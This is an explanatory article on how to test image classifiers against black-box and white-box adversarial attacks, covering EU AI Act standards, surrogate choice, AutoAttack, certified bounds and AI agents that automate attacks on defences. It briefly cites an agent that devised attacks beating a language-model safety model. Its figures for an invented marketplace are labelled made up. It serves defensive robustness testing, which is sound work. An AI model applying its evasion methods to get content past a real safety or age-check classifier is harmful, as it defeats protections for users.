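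According to the regulation, compliance has been harder than expected partly because technical standards arrived late. The most relevant of these is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard from the European standards bodies (prEN 18282). It has clauses on choosing relevant adversarial attacks, designing the tests, stating what the attacker knows and deciding what counts as a pass. But these clauses take up less than two pages and must apply to every kind of high-risk AI system, which leaves little room for details such as which surrogates to use against an image classifier or how long to run an attack. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" but doesn't specify a size. It also lets providers use other measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as they justify those measures in the technical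 documentation.

In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed that draft as still under development, along with one on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. The standard on quality management was already out, but a company can follow a quality procedure and still test its classifier with a weak attack.

Naming the attacks would not show how strong the test was. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, a report from the European standards body ETSI, lists Square Attack and SPSA among the tests that require no knowledge of the model. But Uesato and colleagues found that the strength of SPSA depends heavily on the number of queries, so a tester could report a weak run and a strong one under the same name.

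NIST's 2025 taxonomy is a reference work, so a classifier can't pass or fail it.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, write that regulatory compliance now requires organisations to quantify their adversarial risk. The wording of Article 15 of the EU AI Act is less strict, and they acknowledge that regulators are still struggling to set thresholds. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the article and hope to inform the standards and measurement methods that will support it. For now, a provider has to decide how strong its test attacks should be, and a weak attack takes fewer resources to run and is easier to pass.

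### Have weak tests led to harm?

There is little public evidence that adversarial examples have caused harm. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and reported in slides from February 2023 that they had found no real incident caused by adversarial examples.

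*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, and gives several reasons why they can exaggerate the risk. In some cases, academics attacked a working system without malice, and it is unclear who would want to do so maliciously. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a realistic attacker wants.

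Google added an image classifier to Chrome's phishing detector, which protects billions of users. Outsiders did not know how robust the classifier was, so *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023) tested the detector with targeted evasion attempts. This example does not show that Google had relied on a weak test or that criminals had used adversarial images against the classifier.

A clear case of harm would need evidence that a company relied on a particular test, that the test was weak, and that attackers exploited what it had missed. None of these examples has all three. Such evidence would be hard to find even if the harm were common, because companies seldom publish the tests behind a deployment and an error caused by an adversarial image can look like an ordinary one. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that poor tests do no damage. Still, the figure of 736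 wrong labels per 1,000 hostile images is a projection that assumes somebody actually sends such images.

### Would real attackers use these methods?

Many attackers have easier options. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others for signs of evasion. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reproduces their counts for 100 pages, which include 20 with cropping, 13 with no visible logo, 8 with background patterns and 3 with masking, all techniques that work without a surrogate model.

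The counts are uncertain because two researchers inferred each tactic from the page, and only the attacker could confirm it. The sample may also miss the most effective attacks. A good adversarial image can make a classifier confidently wrong, and pages that the detector confidently accepted were never sent for manual review.

An attack that uses few queries can still take a lot of human work. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit their solution, and the third-placed team was the first. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences, and only three of them gave a cost in dollars.

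*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for systems that detect network intrusions, where outsiders usually can't query the model and the inputs are harder to alter. The objection is weaker for image classifiers because photographs are easier to perturb.

Attackers can also optimise a perturbation without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection that real attackers avoid gradients by assuming that they would search much as a gradient attack does, but try random changes and keep the best. Square Attack does this for images. Attackers who avoid gradients may therefore still use adversarial images.

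The objection does not justify the 5.9% score, because I-FGSM is itself a gradient attack and an attacker who never computes gradients would not run it. An attacker who does compute gradients can run GRA on the same surrogate, using the public code library that accompanies Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark. The score therefore applies only to an attacker who uses gradients but chooses one of the weakest methods available.

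The objection does reduce how much weight any perturbation score deserves as a forecast of incidents. A classifier can withstand every attack in the benchmark and still miss a phishing page with a cropped logo, so a good score is a weak reason to remove a reviewer or a query limit. A bad score is less alarming if the classifier is one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers, all of which an attacker has to get past. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries.

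Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works. If so, a company should give the score more weight once it has dealt with the simple tricks, because optimised perturbations may then be the easiest method left. It should also give the score more weight where one successful image is worth a lot of effort to an attacker. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

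## What would a stronger black-box evaluation consist of?

A stronger evaluation gives the test attacker everything a real attacker could plausibly have, and keeps the worst result for each image. In order, the tester would:

1. State the threat model: the attacker's goal, budget, access and data. Without it, nobody can tell which attacks the test should have included.
2. Attack the whole deployed system, including any resizing, compression or purifier, by submitting ordinary image files. The guided denoiser did well in its designers' white-box tests because the attacks ignored it.
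3. Build images on varied surrogates, some standard and some adversarially trained. Standard surrogates alone greatly understate the damage to defended targets, as Fenaux and colleagues found.
4. Run several attacks on each surrogate until success on the target stops rising. Suya and colleagues recommend this because success and loss on the surrogate are poor guides to when to stop.
5. Add query attacks on the images that survive, in case every surrogate was a poor match.
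6. Count an image as broken if any attack broke it, since one attack may work where another fails.
7. List what the test left out. The score is only an upper bound, and the list helps a reader judge how much lower the true figure could be.

Much of this adapts advice that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019, mainly for white-box tests. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises their checklist as including adaptive attacks, diverse attacks and a check that the attacks have converged.

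As a control, the tester can run the same attacks on an undefended classifier, which takes little extra work. The attacks should make that classifier mislabel nearly every image. The guided denoiser's black-box test would have failed this check, because the undefended classifier still labeled most of the attacked images correctly. Passing the check is not enough if the target is defended and every surrogate is a standard network.

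Counting the worst result per image can also give the attacker more queries than the threat model allows. If the limit is 1,000 queries per image and the tester runs three attacks with 1,000 queries each, the joint score measures robustness against an attacker with 3,000. The tester should divide the 1,000 queries among the attacks and count each submitted transfer image toward that limit.

### Describing the attacker

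Suya and colleagues describe an attacker's access and data in four parts. Suppose an online marketplace uses a classifier to sort sellers' photographs into 40 categories. Knives require an age check, so some sellers want theirs placed in any other category. The upload page shows the top three categories with their scores.

| Part of the scheme | Possible entries | Entry for the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
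| Queries before the final attempt | None, or interactive | Interactive, up to 1,000 uploads per photograph |
| What each answer reveals | Label only, top few scores, or all scores | Top three scores |
| Overlap between the attacker's data and the target's training data | None, partial or complete | Partial: public listings resemble the private training photographs |
| Amount of data at the start | Too little to train a useful model, or enough | Enough: hundreds of thousands of public listings |

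The scheme has a separate note for pretrained models, because an attacker who downloads one gets some benefit from data they never had. A surrogate trained on the same photographs as the target counts as complete overlap, even if the attacker has no photographs.

The four parts allow 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them, including the marketplace's. In eight of those 12, the attacker has plenty of data, but it overlaps only partly or not at all with the target's. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, since people can easily collect somewhat similar images from the internet. Their survey stopped in 2023, so later work may have filled some of these gaps. For combinations that still have no published attack, the tester has to use attacks designed for attackers with less information, which may make the target look more robust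 than it is.

A limit on queries per photograph also doesn't account for an attacker who trains a copy of the target on its outputs, then uses the copy as a surrogate for every later photograph. Suya and colleagues suggest this strategy without testing it, and warn that it can take many queries. One method they cite needs at least four million for CIFAR-10 models. But the attacker only has to train the copy once, so a threat model should state the total number of queries as well as the number per photograph.

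The scheme does not cover the attacker's goal, the perturbation budget or what the attacker knows about the defence. Knowing *whether* the target is defended makes little difference, adding nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet in Fenaux and colleagues' game. They did not study an attacker who knows *which* defence is in use, and that knowledge can matter far more.

### Choosing surrogates by similarity

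Cox and Bunzel propose choosing surrogates by how similar they are to the target, using a measure called *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). CKA compares how two networks group the same images. The tester shows both networks $n$ images and records the responses of one layer in each. For each network, the tester then makes an $n\times n$ table of how similar its responses to every pair of images are, and centres the table so that each row and column averages zero. With $K$ and $L$ for the two centred tables,

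$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

This is the cosine between the two tables, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose each layer gives a single number per image, and the similarity of two responses is their product. The first network responds to three photographs with 1, 1 and −2, so it groups the first two together. The second responds with 1, −2 and 1, so it groups the first and third. Their CKA is 9/36, or 0.25. If the second network had responded with −1, −1 and 2, the CKA would have been 1, because the grouping would match the first network's exactly.

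Cox and Bunzel recommend using more than two surrogates and suggest that five or more may be better. They recommend that at least one have a CKA of about 0.55 or more to the target and at least one have about 0.35 or less. They argue that nobody can map all the adversarial images two models share. Surrogates similar to the target probably share more of these images with it, but several near-identical surrogates would keep finding the same ones, so dissimilar surrogates should widen the search.

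The argument is plausible, but Cox and Bunzel report no experiment. They don't test whether surrogates chosen by CKA break more images than the same number chosen at random or by architecture.

Their thresholds come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 public convolutional networks. The similarity scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, only about four of the 190 pairs would pass each threshold. Many targets would then have no suitable surrogate among the other 19 networks.

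Klause and Bunzel also tested whether similarity predicts transfer. Using simple correlations, they found signs of a link for AlexNet, VGG and DenseNet networks, but none for ResNets or RegNets. They then trained a decision tree to predict success rates from the similarity scores and each network's number of layers. The table shows how often its predictions were within one percentage point of the measured rate.

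| Attacks used to build the images | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner attacks | 71.1% | 91.5% |
| PGD and FGSM | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| All attacks | 3.6% | 8.1% |

Cox and Bunzel overstate this work when they cite it as showing that CKA can estimate the success of black-box attacks. For PGD and FGSM, the basis of most transfer attacks, the tree did worse than always guessing the average. The success rates it predicted well hardly varied between networks. The number of layers also nearly identifies each network, so the tree could have learned the networks' typical success rates without using similarity.

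The measured success rates are puzzling too. Most attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images when transferred, but the average was 87% on the networks they were built for. Targeted PGD transferred more often than untargeted PGD (75% versus 46%), even though its goal is harder. Until someone explains these figures, the experiment is weak evidence for or against CKA.

A more basic problem is that CKA compares responses to a fixed set of images, whereas transfer depends on how the responses change when the pixels do. Two networks could group all the test photographs the same way and still have very different gradients. Computing CKA also requires the target's internal responses, which an outside tester doesn't have. An owner with the weights can instead measure the cosine between the gradients directly.

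TransferBench found that surrogates from the target's own family work best, so some kinds of similarity matter, although no surrogate architecture dominated in Mao and colleagues' cloud tests. A tester should first choose surrogates that include both standard and adversarially trained networks, and both convolutional networks and transformers. CKA could then help to choose among the remaining candidates. A tester who relied on CKA alone could meet both thresholds with only standard convolutional networks.

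### Should the owner also run a white-box test?

A model owner who has the weights should normally run a white-box test too and report its result separately. The main reason is that black-box attacks improve, as they did against ensemble adversarial training. A white-box test can reveal adversarial images before outsiders learn how to find them.

Weights can also leak, and if a company adapts a public network, much of its classifier is effectively public already. White-box tests are useful for ranking models too, since Djilani and colleagues found in RobustBlack that robustness to white-box attacks generally carries over to black-box ones.

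Comparing the two scores can also reveal gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, makes this comparison in its preliminary checks and uses a difference of 0.15 as its threshold.

Fenaux and colleagues argue against relying on white-box tests because companies guard their weights closely, which makes white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems. They also argue that query limits can largely stop query attacks. That leaves transfer attacks, which need only one submission, as the most realistic threat.

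The white-box score can be too strict for such an attacker. In RobustBlack, AutoAttack succeeded on 26% of images against an adversarially trained Swin-L, while BASES with robust surrogates succeeded on 13%. A company that accepts success rates of up to 20% would reject this classifier based on AutoAttack but accept it based on BASES. Rejecting it could have a drawback, because more robust alternatives may misclassify more clean images. In Fenaux and colleagues' collection, defended networks correctly classified 71.66% of clean ImageNet images on average, compared with 75.78% for undefended ones.

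These objections are good reasons not to use the white-box score to predict what outsiders will achieve, but weaker reasons to skip the test. The company in this example would learn that twice as many images are vulnerable as its black-box attack found, and could then decide how much to trust its query limits and the secrecy of its weights.

### What AutoAttack and RobustBench can do

For an ordinary neural network, the usual white-box test is AutoAttack. Its four attacks fail for different reasons:

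- An untargeted version of PGD that reduces its own step size when progress stalls, so the tester doesn't have to choose one.
- A targeted version that uses a ratio of differences between the network's scores as its loss. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network can't weaken the attack merely by producing larger scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that gives the image another label.
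- Square Attack, which needs no gradient.

The fixed settings make results comparable and leave less room for careless or convenient choices. Running a reduced version of the package tends to raise the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used three attacks and a quarter of the test images to save computation, and its robust accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on the public leaderboard.

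That leaderboard is RobustBench, which lists more than 120 models and offers over 80 of them for download. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the leading CIFAR-10 model in June 2026 was a very large convolutional network by Bartoldson and colleagues. The downloadable models also give black-box testers a convenient source of adversarially trained surrogates.

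RobustBench restricts which models it accepts, to exclude defences that only make gradient attacks ineffective. It also invites tailored attacks, especially where AutoAttack appears to overestimate robustness, and aims to publish the lowest robust accuracy found for each model.

A defence with an unusual component can still fool AutoAttack. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that give each real label a dummy twin and accept either as the right answer. An attack that pushes the image away from the real label can end up at its twin, and so achieve nothing. DAWA pushes the image away from both. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

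| Defence with dummy labels, by training method | AutoAttack | DAWA | Longer version of DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 58.6% | 32.0% | 29.5% |
| Consistency-AT | 57.2% | 34.0% | 31.3% |
| MART | 50.2% | 40.7% | 39.8% |

AutoAttack took about 4,900 steps and the shorter version of DAWA only 100. But because the shorter version targeted the right weakness, it lowered the first defence's accuracy by nearly 27 points more than AutoAttack did. A tester should therefore treat AutoAttack as a minimum and add a tailored attack whenever the system contains something other than an ordinary network.

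### What a proof adds

A *certified bound* is a proven lower limit on robust accuracy, like the one for the MNIST model in the first section. It is the share of images for which the tester can prove that the classifier gives the right label and that no permitted change to the image alters that label. The bound holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, whether or not the attacker has the model's weights.

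One kind of proof tracks ranges of values through the network. For example, if a classifier takes two colour values, and its margin changes by at most 2 per step in the first and 1 per step in the second, then changing each value by up to one step can lower the margin by at most 3. An image with a margin of 5 is therefore safe against such changes. In a deep network, the calculated ranges usually become wider than necessary from layer to layer, so an image without a proof may also be safe.

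Randomised smoothing takes another approach. The classifier labels many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the network labels at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies correctly, with $p$ above one half, no change can alter the answer if its ℓ2 size is less than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $p=99\%$, the guaranteed size is 0.58. That is small for a large photograph. Changing all 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet input by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 6.1, ten times too large. The same guarantee covers an ℓ∞ budget of only about 0.4/255, which is less than one step.

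Fenaux and colleagues write that provable defences often require too much computation to be practical. Most reports on large image classifiers will therefore lack a useful certified bound, and should include a note that it is missing.

### Can AI agents design the tailored attacks?

Tailored attacks take a lot of expert time, which is one reason testers leave them out. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI agents could carry out these attacks. Each agent received the code of a published defence, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and was asked for adversarial versions of the images. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the adversarial images fell below half its accuracy on clean ones. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course.

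General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that worked in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in this first version of the study, it got this far on the 51 real implementations:

| Stage | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its scores | 31 |
| Make the system differentiable, so that it has a gradient | 22 |
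| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful iterated attack | 11 |

Most failures happened before the agent attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. When a defence had masked gradients that were still nonzero, the agent never found the right fix.

Newer models soon did better. In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations, and that several agents together broke 37% of these and 87% of the tidier ones.

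These results are probably out of date. The latest model on the benchmark's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the page doesn't show how much agents have improved since. *Claudini* describes an agent that devised new attacks on language models. These attacks succeeded up to 40% of the time against one safety model, compared with 10% or less for existing attacks.

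Even the early agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so it makes sense to include one in a test. The tester can easily verify an agent's success by checking the budget and running the images through the real system. An agent's failure is weak evidence of robustness, particularly if it never got the code to run, so testers should report which stage it reached.

### A sample report

Here is how the invented marketplace might report its test. All the figures are made up.

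| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The deployed classifier, with the upload page's resizing and JPEG compression |
| Attacker | The seller described above: top three scores, no weights, up to 1,000 uploads per photograph, any label except "knife" |
| Budget | 8/255 per colour value, applied to the file before upload |
| Images | 1,000 knife photographs, drawn at random from past uploads |
| Surrogates | A standard and an adversarially trained version of ResNet-50 and Swin-B, all adapted to public listings; used singly and as a pool of four |
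| Transfer attacks | MI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM, GRA and OPS, with the number of steps chosen on 200 other photographs |
| Query attacks | Square Attack, adapted to the resizing, with 600 uploads; SignFlip, which uses only labels, with 300 |
| Total uploads | At most 920 per photograph, including 20 transfer images |
| White-box attacks | AutoAttack and a tailored attack that takes the resizing and compression into account |
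| Control | The same black-box attacks left an undefended classifier with 2% accuracy |
| Ordinary errors | 6% of knife photographs missed; 3% of other items labelled as knives |

The rate for other items matters because a classifier that called everything a knife would have perfect robust accuracy on this test.

In the results, each row adds its attacks to those above it. A photograph counts as correct only if it has survived them all.

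| Attacks | Photographs still labelled "knife" | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 940 | 94.0% |
| Transfer from standard surrogates | 871 | 87.1% |
| Transfer from robust surrogates and the pool | 715 | 71.5% |
| Square Attack | 652 | 65.2% |
| SignFlip | 618 | 61.8% |
| White-box attacks | 412 | 41.2% |

The worst-case result is 61.8% for the outsider (95% interval 59% to 65%) and 41.2% for an attacker with the weights (38% to 44%). Stopping the test after the standard surrogates would have given 87.1% for the outsider, which is at least 25 points too high.

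The marketplace did not try surrogates trained on the classifier's outputs, larger budgets, or changes such as cropping and rotation. It also has no certified bound, so it can't claim that the classifier stops at least 62% of evasive sellers, or any other minimum share.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that, on photographs like these, a seller without the weights can get at least about 35% of knives past the age check, using at most 920 uploads per knife and changes of at most 8/255. Someone with the weights can get at least about 56% past it.
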